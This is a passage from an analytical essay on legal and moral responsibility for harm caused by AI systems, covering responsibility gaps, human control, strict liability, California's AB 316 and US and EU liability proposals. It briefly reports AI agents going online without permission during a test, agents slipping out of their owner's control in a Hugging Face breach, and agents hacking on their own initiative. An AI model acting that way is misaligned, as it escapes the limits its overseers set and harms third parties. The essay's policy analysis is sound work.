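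It's also harder for a large company to say that its decision would have made no difference. Suppose five companies lead the field, and the custom of testing each new model for six months will survive if at least four of them keep to it. One company's decision determines whether the custom survives if exactly three of the other four keep to it. If the company gives each of the others a 50% chance of doing so, the chance of this is 25%. Even if it gives each of them only a 20% chance, its decision matters about one time in 40, compared with two in a million for a confident lender.

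Companies that have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe can't claim afterwards that nobody foresaw one, though the warning alone doesn't prove that any of them could have prevented it.

Pressure from rivals is a different and more serious excuse. A company that tests for six months while its rivals test for one may lose its customers and investors, and with them any influence over how the technology develops. Holding back might even make things worse if a less careful company takes its place, which is the same reason Thompson's Nazi officer had for staying in his post.

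The strength of the excuse depends on whether it's true. All five companies may believe that their rivals are less careful, but the least careful one must be wrong. A company that relies on this excuse should also have tried the alternatives, such as publicly offering to keep to six months of testing if the others do. The company also contributes to the pressure it complains about. Each of five equally strong AI companies provides a quarter of the competition that any other one faces, while each of 80 similar lenders provides only a tiny share.

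States can make a stronger case, since no higher authority can enforce an agreement between them. Bob Work, a former US defence official whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, thought the United States would choose autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An army in that position may have no safe option. But in defending their decision as the best one available, its leaders would be acknowledging that they made it.

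Every company and state might really choose the least bad option, and the disaster might still happen. That would be a many-hands gap even though only a few actors were involved, as with the committee of three. But an investigator could examine each actor's reasons and wouldn't have to accept "competition" as an explanation.

### How each mechanism feeds the other

A good argument against dividing cases too strictly is that each mechanism tends to produce the other. Competition encourages companies to hand decisions to fast, opaque systems, because close human supervision slows them down. These systems then bring in more contributors. If one agent starts three others and each new agent does the same, the group will contain 121 agents after four rounds. Some will probably use tools from companies that the first agent's owner has never heard of.

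Dispersal, in turn, makes systems harder to understand. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues found in both the literature and their interviews that whenever a system passes from one company to another, some documentation goes missing and some details become trade secrets. Dispersal also gives each company someone else to blame. Their method shows that experts describe these links, but not how strong they are. The sepsis experiment is more direct evidence, because dividing the work among several agents changed what the same model did. The effect was also hard to forecast, since Mythos Preview showed the largest difference between team and single agent on one task and the smallest on another.

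*Operational Agency* describes a case where machine autonomy and dispersed human contribution may be impossible to separate as causes of a responsibility gap. On platforms built for AI agents to interact with one another, an agent may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user. The agent is unpredictable because so many people contributed to its surroundings.

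This is a problem for the replacement and merging tests, which change one feature and hold the other fixed. If we replace an agent with a predictable tool that can't start other agents, we also remove most of the contributors. The test would then point to a machine-autonomy gap, even though the number of contributors was part of what made the harm hard to foresee. It makes little sense to ask which gap a system like this really has.

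It still makes sense to ask about particular decisions. The owner of the 121 agents may be unable to say which of them caused a harm, or whose tool it was using. But she decided to let the first agent start others without a limit, and she could have foreseen that she might lose track of them, even without knowing what the hundredth would do.

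## Remedies for harm from unpredictable machines

The owner of the 121 agents can't predict what the hundredth will do, and she may be unable to stop it in time. Better design might give her some of the control and foresight she lacks. If it doesn't, the law can still require her to pay compensation for the harm, and she can still choose to take responsibility for it.

### Designing for human control

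The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
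- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine constantly. A soldier who approves every target a machine suggests, with no time to look at any of them, has little control. A lift that won't move while its doors are open responds to the reason that matters most, even when nobody is watching it.

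Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who distinguished the four responsibility gaps, recommend designing for this kind of control to address all four. In the clinic, it would satisfy the unmet control condition. The developer could make the system send doubtful scans to a radiologist, who might then notice the tumours. But if the system labelled those scans healthy with high confidence, it would not send them. A machine-autonomy gap is most plausible where nobody imagined the failure, and so where nobody is likely to have built a safeguard against it.

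Human supervision also requires more people as machines get faster. If an agent takes 20,000 actions a day and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 56 hours, or seven people working eight-hour days. If one supervisor checks only the actions that another program flags as suspicious, she depends on that program to detect failures nobody has seen before. A company might still name her as the person in control, which would make her a moral crumple zone. That would abuse the tracing condition, since she wouldn't really understand what the system could do.

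Hindriks and Veluwenkamp focus less on who controls the machine than on how dangerous it is. *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) concludes that designers, manufacturers and regulators must prevent control gaps by keeping the risk at a morally acceptable level. For example, a self-driving car need not care about cyclists' safety, but it must avoid them about as reliably as a driver who does.

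This approach requires people to have control when they decide whether to release a system, rather than while it is running. The developer can't step in during every scan, but she can refuse to release a system that is too risky. If she releases it anyway, she is to blame for that decision, even if the failure itself surprises her.

Much then depends on which risks are acceptable. Self-driving cars might kill half as many people as human drivers do but twice as many cyclists, and a regulator can't use the idea of a control gap to decide whether to allow them. The idea also doesn't help the victims of a machine whose risk was acceptable. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the patient's death an accident, and they may well be right, but the family may still have lost the income it lived on.

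### Strict liability

Strict liability would let the family claim that money without proving anyone was at fault. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, courts have applied it to certain products, to owners of dangerous animals and to other abnormally dangerous activities. In product cases, US courts usually consider whether the design, manufacture or warnings were defective, not how careful the maker was. The victim can sue any company in the supply chain, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains.

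This makes the knowledge condition largely unnecessary. The family could accept that no expert would have foreseen the failure and still win. Strict liability has long covered animals that nobody can fully predict, so the view that AI's unpredictability makes existing liability law inadequate is least convincing here. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes that view as common and calls the thinking behind it technological exceptionalism.

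Another argument for strict liability is that it would be fairer, because it would move the risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI (Factkeepers, *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, 2026).

The economic argument is about precautions. Suppose a company runs an AI system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 million harm. The expected harm is $10 million ÷ 1,000, or $10,000 a year. A precaution that would remove the risk costs $6,000 a year, so it is worth taking. Whether the company takes it depends on what it expects to pay:

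| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Negligence, with unforeseeable harm excused | $0 | $6,000 |

The precaution saves the company $4,000 a year under strict liability, but under the negligence rule it costs the company $6,000 and saves it nothing, because the victims bear the harm.

Negligence would work as well as strict liability if the court counted this risk, because it is careless to save $6,000 by exposing other people to an expected loss of $10,000. The two rules differ only when the company can argue in its defense that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

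A company can weigh the risk of a harm even when nobody can foresee the particular failure that would cause it. Perhaps about one in 1,000 comparable systems has caused a harm of similar size each year, always in a different way. The company can then take a general precaution, such as limiting how much the system does without human approval. A court that asks only whether the company could have foreseen the particular failure would excuse it for not taking that precaution.

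If nobody suspects any danger, strict liability makes the company compensate the victim but doesn't make it more careful in advance. It does give companies a reason to look for undiscovered dangers, whereas a rule that excuses ignorance can reward them for not looking.

Jurors may be less willing to excuse companies than this example assumes. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. If they do, negligence will work more like strict liability in practice.

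### When the company can't pay, or the law isn't so strict

The arithmetic assumes that the company has $10 million. If it has only $2 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected bill falls to $2,000 and the $6,000 precaution costs more than it saves the company. Legislators could require insurance. An insurer that had to cover the whole $10 million would charge at least $10,000 a year, and could offer a large discount to a customer that removed the risk. But insurance doesn't help with a disaster large enough to ruin the insurers too.

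Existing strict liability also has limits. People who carry on abnormally dangerous activities are strictly liable only for *foreseeable* harms, according to *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). If a court required the particular failure to be foreseeable, the developer could again argue that she could not have foreseen it. In product cases, many US courts decide whether a design is defective by comparing it with a safer one that the maker could reasonably have used. The family might lose if no safer diagnostic system was possible. It is also unsettled how far courts will treat AI applications as products.

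Strict liability can also drive useful systems off the market. Suppose the clinic's system prevents $50,000 worth of harm a year by finding tumours that doctors miss, and causes $10,000 worth in other ways. If the developer earns only $8,000 a year from it and has to pay for all the harm it causes, she will withdraw it, and patients will be $40,000 a year worse off. She could keep it on the market by charging more, if the clinic can afford it.

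### Strict liability and the lenders

Strict liability would help the district much less than the patient's family. None of the 80 scoring rules was defective, and lending isn't an abnormally dangerous activity. But suppose a special law made any lender that caused a district to lose its credit pay for the loss, however careful the lender was.

The district would still have to prove causation. Each lender would defeat the claim under the but-for test, because the other 79 were more than the 60 needed to cause the loss. Strict liability removes the developer's best excuse, that she couldn't have known, but the lenders keep theirs, which is that individually they made no difference.

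The result would be different if exactly 60 lenders had tightened, because each would have been necessary for the loss and all 60 would be liable. With one more lender, none would have been necessary and none would be liable, and it would be strange for the law to excuse everyone because too many took part.

The law would also do little to discourage them. The lender that had a 2% chance of being the deciding one expected to save $50,000 by tightening. The district can collect its $8 million only once, so 60 liable lenders would pay about $133,000 each if they shared the bill equally. A 2% chance of paying $133,000 is an expected cost of less than $2,700, so the lender would still tighten.

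A court could use the looser test of causation, under which all 80 lenders count as causes. But it would then have to decide how much each should pay, and strict liability doesn't determine that.

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316 is a more modest remedy. The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to civil cases against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (AGORA, *California AB 316*, 2025).

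California's AB 316 removes an argument about causation, but it doesn't supply foresight or control. In ordinary tort law, an independent force can break the causal chain between a defendant's conduct and the harm. AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that their own machine was such a force. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a software firm that skips recommended safety checks to cut costs. A car using its software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian wins if she can show flaws in the design or testing, even if the AI acted autonomously.

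But defendants may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and they may show that somebody else was at fault. So the developer in the clinic can't say that the program caused the harm and she didn't, but she can still give her real excuse, that no expert could have foreseen the failure. In a negligence case, she may not need a defence, because the family has to prove that she created an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

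TechNet, an industry group, objected in May 2025 that the bill ruled out arguments about foreseeability and risked imposing strict liability. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. Amendments in September spelled out the remaining defences. The legislature's analysis of the amended bill still describes the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably as "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which a judge would probably follow over the analysis.

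The barred defence may never have helped defendants much. In *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Rules Committee found no example of a defendant succeeding with it. The one attempt it cites is from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

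According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), a German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Google couldn't excuse itself by saying that users can check the facts, or that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

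If a summary is Google's statement, it doesn't matter that nobody at Google could have predicted its wording. That would be a weak excuse anyway, because Google could predict that some summaries would be wrong. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries, and calculates that with more than 5 trillion searches a year, Google would produce 16,000 false summaries a second. His figure assumes that every search produces a summary, but errors would be certain even at a hundredth of that rate. The ruling may not be final, and Schneier discusses only what would follow if it holds.

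Schneier would like the law to treat AI agents in general as agents of whoever deploys them. *Insuring emerging risks* likewise suggests that courts could extend an employer's liability for employees to AI agents. But employers are liable only for what employees do within the scope of their work, so the owner of a rogue agent might still use its autonomy as an excuse by arguing that it had acted outside that scope.

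Attributing a system's act to its developer also doesn't establish that the act was wrongful. A false statement about someone can be unlawful in itself, but a doctor who misses a tumour is generally liable for malpractice only if she fell below professional standards. Treating the system's reading of a scan as the developer's own would still leave the patient's family having to show fault.

A remedy also requires somebody to attribute the act to. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to model the law of AI on medieval English animal law. They compare New York City's chatbot, which told businesses that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, to a Pomeranian, because it is a low-risk system with a clear owner. They compare a system that decides which emergency patients to treat first to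 a pit bull, which is dangerous but still has an owner who can be liable. Dangerous systems with no identifiable owner are like wolves, which have no owner to sue. Farrar counts the Hugging Face breach as a version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an owner, OpenAI, even while they were out of its control.

### Lawsuits or new rules in the United States

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the former White House AI adviser David Sacks agrees, and that both think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, the administration's new AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately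 and repair any harm, but didn't say what would happen if they failed to.

This policy depends on a court being able to find someone liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main US hacking law requires proof of intent. If an agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, its owner didn't intend the break-in, and the agent can't be prosecuted because it isn't a person. This is a legal counterpart of Sparrow's argument about the bombing.

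In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) had earlier answered Kevin Frazier, who argued that different rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that it was too early to rely on tort law because the norms of AI were still forming. Unsettled norms make negligence difficult to apply, since a court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done, but they matter much less under strict liability.

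*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

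The bill therefore still requires fault, but it lowers the requirement from intent to something closer to carelessness. It also requires developers to foresee a capability rather than a particular attack, which is sensible when they can predict the kinds of things a machine might do but not its specific actions. A developer whose agent had an ability that nobody suspected would still have an excuse. Few leading companies could now use that excuse for hacking, because they test their models for the ability to do it.

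*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, a draft bill by the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability would remove the excuse that the Hawley–Murphy bill leaves to careful developers.

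Neither proposal appeared to have become law by early December 2026, and the Senate bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Hawley's support for new rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). On 2 December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) still found essential gaps in liability for harm from agents, especially for the companies that develop the models.

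### Paying without blaming

One can object that liability doesn't close a responsibility gap, because it only compensates victims and doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame. If the patient's family wins its case under strict liability, it gets the money but still doesn't know whether anyone did wrong.

The usual reply is that compensation was never meant to settle blame. A developer who took every reasonable precaution may not be to blame, but the family still needs the money. If she was careless, paying them doesn't make her any less to blame. Strict liability also strengthens Königs's argument that people still have reason to be careful, because the argument no longer depends on telling careful people from careless ones when both have to pay.

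This reply is sound but incomplete, because strict liability can make blame harder to settle. In a negligence trial, the family's lawyers have to find out how the developer tested the system and what she knew. Under strict liability, neither affects whether she must pay, so the court may never examine them. A rich company might even treat the payments as an ordinary cost of business. The problem is clearest in Sparrow's bombing example, where the dead soldiers' relatives would have good reason to feel insulted by a cheque with no inquiry.

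Governments can avoid this by separating the question of compensation from the question of fault. A court can order compensation quickly while a separate body investigates, much as air accident investigators work independently of the lawsuits that follow a crash. If nobody was at fault, the investigation can't change that, but it can at least establish it.

### Taking responsibility

Some philosophers think a person who isn't to blame can close part of the gap by volunteering to take responsibility. David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) concerns events just outside what a person is responsible for, such as the harm a blameless driver causes. In Enoch's view, the driver isn't responsible for the harm, but morality may require her to *take* responsibility for it. Doing so makes her responsible, much as making a promise creates an obligation.

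Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) applies a similar idea to people who build autonomous systems. Goetze calls them morally entangled with what their systems do, even when they aren't to blame. A parent whose child breaks a neighbour's window will usually apologise and offer to pay, and we would think less of a parent who only said he hadn't broken it himself.

In *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argues that people should make themselves *answerable* for a machine's harm after it has happened. Kiener rejects Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's earlier proposal that a military commander could agree beforehand to accept blame and punishment for whatever an autonomous weapon did. This seems right, because an innocent person can't come to deserve punishment by agreeing to it, but she can give the victims a right to question her that they didn't have before.

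Taking responsibility makes foresight and control during the accident unnecessary, because the new obligation comes from the person's own act. It works well in the clinic. The developer can meet the family, tell them everything she knows and doesn't know, and promise to warn others who run similar systems. (If Kiener is right about strict answerability, she owed them most of this already.)

Voluntarily taking responsibility works as a remedy only if somebody is willing to do it, and a company that lost control of its machine has good reason to keep quiet. The volunteer may also be the wrong person, such as a junior engineer who steps forward to protect her employer. The gesture can also be empty. Thompson complained about politicians who took responsibility and thereby ended the search for whoever was at fault. A sensible test is whether the volunteer accepts a burden, for example by opening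 her records to an outside investigator.

Lawyers often advise against such openness, because an apology or a frank account of what went wrong may help prove negligence in court. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay whether or not she had been careless, so she would have less to lose by being candid. Strict liability may therefore make it easier for her to tell the family what happened, even though it gives a court less reason to ask her.

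## Remedies for harm from many contributors

The lenders' case needs different remedies from the developer's, because strict liability leaves the lenders' excuses intact. When many people contribute to a harm, each may be excused because their share seems too small to count, because they know only part of what is going on, or because they could not have changed the result by holding back. A remedy for a many-hands gap has to remove at least one of these excuses.

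The merging test was to imagine one person who knew and controlled everything the contributors did. Most remedies are meant to make part of this real, either by giving someone the missing knowledge and power or by making the contributors pay or act as one.

### Giving someone the job in advance

Thompson reports that when BP's drilling rig exploded in 2010, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. If everyone assumes that safety is somebody else's job, each person's failure looks minor afterwards. An obvious remedy is to settle who must do what before anything goes wrong.

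The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), AI companies must assign four responsibilities for large-scale risks, which are roughly supervising the whole process (oversight), managing the risks (ownership), helping and watching the risk managers (support and monitoring), and checking that it all works (assurance). Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

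Access to information matters most when each person knows only part of it. At OpenAI, one team had seen agents going online without permission about a month before the on-call staff let the test continue. A person assigned to collect such reports would have known about both warnings.

A role can also turn a small share of responsibility into a large one. An engineer who overlooks one odd result among thousands makes a minor mistake, but someone whose whole job is to investigate odd results commits a serious fault by ignoring it. And if she can stop the test herself, she can't say that it would have gone ahead anyway. So a named role can block all three routes, provided it comes with information and authority. Without them, the company has only decided in advance whom to blame unfairly. After the September 11 attacks, the United States created a director of national intelligence to coordinate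 its agencies, but Thompson notes that the director never received the necessary power over budgets and staff.

Assigning roles does nothing for the lenders, because they have no common employer to assign them.

### Thompson's overseers

One could also blame whoever designed a faulty organisation. Thompson thinks this usually raises the problem of many hands again, because many people shape an organisation over many years. Some of those who knew about its defects had no power to fix them, and some who had the power didn't know.

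He therefore proposes that after a disaster, investigators should find out which failures were individual mistakes and which came from the organisation's structure. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor that structure and, when necessary, change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, we will know whom to blame, even if many people contribute to the next disaster.

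Thompson wants these overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't later plead pressure or ignorance. The two requirements can conflict, because people often learn what is really happening in an organisation from friends who work there.

The oil spill illustrates the need for independence. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling also had to promote it, and it exempted companies from many of its rules. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson would add a council of citizens, who would be more willing to challenge the experts. Alaska got one after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but a proposal to require such councils elsewhere failed in Congress.

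Thompson's other example is the credit-rating agencies, which gave their highest ratings to some very risky securities before the financial crisis of 2007. The banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The Senate approved a plan for an independent board to choose which agency would rate each new security, but Congress dropped it from the final law. Thompson likes that the board would not have checked the ratings itself, because overseers who repeat one another's work recreate the problem of many hands and then need overseeing themselves.

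He admits that it is ironic to remedy too many hands by adding more, but replies that the new hands would have more precise duties. This is a good answer as long as the duties are separate. If three committees must each approve the same release, each may review it less carefully because it expects the others to read the file.

An outside overseer could help the lenders' district. A regulator that saw all 80 plans in advance would foresee the result, and if it could also delay the changes, it would have the power that none of the lenders had. If it then did nothing, it would deserve substantial blame. An overseer would close the gap by adding someone who can be blamed, but the lenders' own excuses would be as good as before.

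### Changing who decides last

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, show that a procedure can close a responsibility gap and still leave responsibility diffused. They count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if she could have guaranteed that it wouldn't happen, whatever the others did. If nobody could have, there is a gap. If several people could have, responsibility is diffused, and each may leave it to the others. In their example, a dance team must present a woman and a man in matching costumes. Ann, Bob and Charles each own a red, a white and a blue costume, but they choose without consulting one another and arrive in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. If Ann had chosen first and the men had known her choice, either man could have matched her, which closes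 the gap but diffuses responsibility. If the men had chosen first and Ann last, knowing their choices, she alone could have guaranteed a match, so there would be neither a gap nor diffusion. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a procedure for gaps is Π₃-complete and checking it for diffusion is Π₂-complete, so a fast method that works in every case almost certainly doesn't exist. Surprisingly, checking for both at once is also only Π₂-complete.

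Changing the order in which the lenders decide would not help. The district loses its credit if 60 of the 100 lenders tighten, so its credit is safe only once 41 have held back. A lender can guarantee the district's credit only if 40 others have already held back, and only 20 ever did. Jiang and Naumov give the simpler example of clemency in many American states, where the clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row. If both refuse, neither could have saved the prisoner alone, whoever decided first.

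One can object that this definition of responsibility is too demanding, since it excuses anyone who could have made a harm much less likely but not impossible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* adds a way to hold someone responsible for the gap itself. If a conference never reviews a paper, the reviewer assigned to it is at fault. If no reviewer was assigned, the organiser is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. The paper proves that when people act in turn, once each, somebody is always responsible, either for the harm or for a gap at some level. With 100 lenders, though, the proof allows for up to 100 levels, and nobody would feel much blame for something so remote.

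The conference example captures what is wrong with a company that never assigned anyone to collect warnings. The person who should have assigned that job failed in her own duty.

### Mapping who was responsible for what

Porter and colleagues offer a method for working out responsibility in a complicated case. An investigator starts with the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and must specify every part of it. The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, though they hold that an AI system can't be liable or to blame. The occurrence may be a decision, an omission or a consequence. "Responsible" may mean that the actor caused the occurrence, had a duty concerning it, is liable for it or is morally responsible for it.

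They apply this to an imaginary accident in which a crewless cargo ship hits another vessel and kills several of its crew. The investigator starts with the collision and works backwards. A remote operator saw the danger but lost the connection before she could steer the ship away. The ship then took over, but salt on its camera lenses kept it from detecting the other vessel. The investigator next identifies the parties who contributed to these failures, such as the communications company, the ship's owner and the makers of its systems. The investigator can then ask what duty each party had, and whether it could have controlled and foreseen the result.

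The operator doesn't seem to be to blame, because she had a duty to avoid a collision but no means of doing so. Anyone responsible for maintaining the cameras is a more likely candidate, because they could have foreseen that dirty lenses are dangerous at sea and done something about it.

A map of this kind makes it harder to blame whoever was nearest. Engineers can also draw one before an accident to look for duties that nobody has or that nobody could fulfil, such as the expectation, mentioned by Porter and colleagues, that a driver can safely take control of an automated car in under ten seconds. A map helps mainly when each person knows only a part, because it combines what they know.

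Porter and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem of many hands. A map of the lending case would have 80 causal arrows, each from a lender to the same loss. None would represent a duty to keep the district supplied with credit. The map would make this duty gap easy to see, but someone would still have to fill it.

### Making each contributor liable for the whole

Under joint and several liability, courts can let a victim claim the whole loss from any liable party, however small that party's share. That party can then seek contributions from the others.

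Suppose a court finds all 80 lenders liable for the district's $8 million loss, but 30 of them are insolvent. If each lender is liable for only an equal share of $100,000, the 50 solvent lenders pay $5 million and the district does not recover the other $3 million. Under joint and several liability, the district recovers the full $8 million, and if the solvent lenders split it equally, each pays $160,000.

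The lenders' final shares depend on what they can claim from one another. If the district collects everything from one lender, and that lender can recover only $100,000 from each of the other 49, it gets back $4.9 million and loses $3.1 million. That seems harsh for a firm that raised its pass mark by a few points. Even if the 50 lenders split the loss equally, each pays $160,000, including $60,000 that bankrupt competitors should have paid. But someone has to bear the missing $3 million, and the district did nothing to cause the loss. This argument for charging the lenders is stronger if they acted wrongly than if each did what was reasonable on its evidence.

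Joint and several liability only settles who pays a debt that already exists. Under the but-for test, none of the 80 lenders is liable, so there is no debt to share. Joint and several liability helps the district only if the court uses the looser test, under which all 80 count as causes.

The choice of test also affects whether lenders tighten in the first place. The lender that expects between 35 and 84 of the others to tighten, with each number equally likely, would save $50,000 by tightening too. Under the but-for test, its expected bill was less than $2,700. Under the looser test, it is liable if at least 59 of the others tighten, which has a 52% chance of happening. It would then pay about $112,000 on average, if all the lenders stay solvent and share the bill equally. Its expected bill is therefore about $58,000, which is more than it would save, so it has a reason not to tighten.

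Even a lender confident that about 79 others will tighten now expects to pay $100,000 if it does the same. It should therefore avoid tightening, although its choice wouldn't change what happens to the district. This result would be strange if liability were supposed to follow blame, but it makes sense as an incentive, because the district keeps its credit if 21 lenders reason this way. Dividing a total equally can be a good way to make a group pay for what its members did together, even though Parfit was right that it is a bad way to measure what each person did.

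### Market-share liability

Judith Sindell had cancer, which she attributed to DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors had prescribed to her mother to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share, unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

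The reasoning works best over many cases. A company that sold 10% of the pills probably caused about 10% of the injuries. If 1,000 women have suffered equal losses, the company pays a tenth of each loss, or 100 full losses in total. It therefore pays about as much as it would if every woman knew which company had made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell*, one company had made the pills, but the evidence didn't show which, as in the chewing gum case. Market-share liability addresses that lack of evidence, so it doesn't prevent a many-hands gap from arising by any of the three routes. In the lending case, everybody knows what each lender did, but no lender caused the loss by itself.

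A court could still use the formula once it had found the lenders liable on other grounds. A lender that had made 5% of the district's loans would pay $400,000, and one that had made 0.1% would pay $8,000. This is fairer than charging each of them $100,000, though the number of applicants each lender turned away would be an even better measure. But the California court later held, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), that a company in such cases pays only its own share, so the district would again be unable to recover the shares of bankrupt lenders.

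The rule might fit some AI cases better, such as one where a fraudster cheats a pensioner with the help of one of five chatbots and the records don't show which. The companies could still reasonably object that DES was the same drug whoever made it, while one chatbot may refuse to help with fraud far more often than another. Market share would therefore be a poor guide to which company's chatbot was probably involved.

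### The European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules and covers software, including AI. It applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive makes companies jointly and severally liable if more than one is liable for the same damage. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian because another firm's navigation software was defective. She can claim the whole amount from either the robot's maker or the software firm. Whichever pays can seek a share from the other under national law, except that the maker can't if the software firm is small and the maker waived that right in their contract. The maker also can't reduce what it owes her by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed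 to the accident.

Someone harmed by a robot whose maker is based outside the EU can seek compensation from the importer. If she can't identify any liable company in the EU, a shop that sold the robot becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds their code into its product is liable for defects in that code.

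Under these rules, the victim needn't show that anyone was careless, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it knew only its own part. The size of each company's contribution also doesn't affect whether she is compensated. If all the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate her through a special scheme, but they don't have to.

She must still prove that the defect caused her injury. A court can presume this if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. This helps people who can't find out how a machine works. It wouldn't help the district, which knows exactly what happened, because no single lender's decision made the difference. None of the scoring rules was defective either, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out.

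The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposed companion law, would have covered any type of damage or victim, as long as somebody was at fault. Digital Watch's *European Commission proposes directive on civil liability rules for AI* reports that the directive would have helped, among others, people who suffered discrimination when an employer used AI in recruitment.

The proposal would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a victim sued. In the wording that EU Monitor reproduces, if a company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company showed otherwise. If the victim proved fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this had led to what the AI system did.

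The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement among member states. It did so that October, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The withdrawal hurts an applicant who suspects that one lender's AI system turned her down because of her ethnicity, since she now has to rely on whatever her own country's law provides.

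The district lost much less, because the proposal would have made it easier to connect a lender's fault with its own system's decisions, but not to connect those decisions with the loss of credit across the district. That second connection is the one that fails the but-for test. The proposal dealt with what victims can't find out about a company, but a many-hands gap can arise because the contributors don't know enough about one another.

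The debate has since reopened. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October parliamentary debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, and the centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act was enough. A Green member wanted the new law to also cover testing and development. Such a law could cover incidents like the breach of Hugging Face, which happened during a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the AI supply chain among the problems now under discussion.

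### Developers and deployers in the AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill, would place most of the liability on developers. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also be strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

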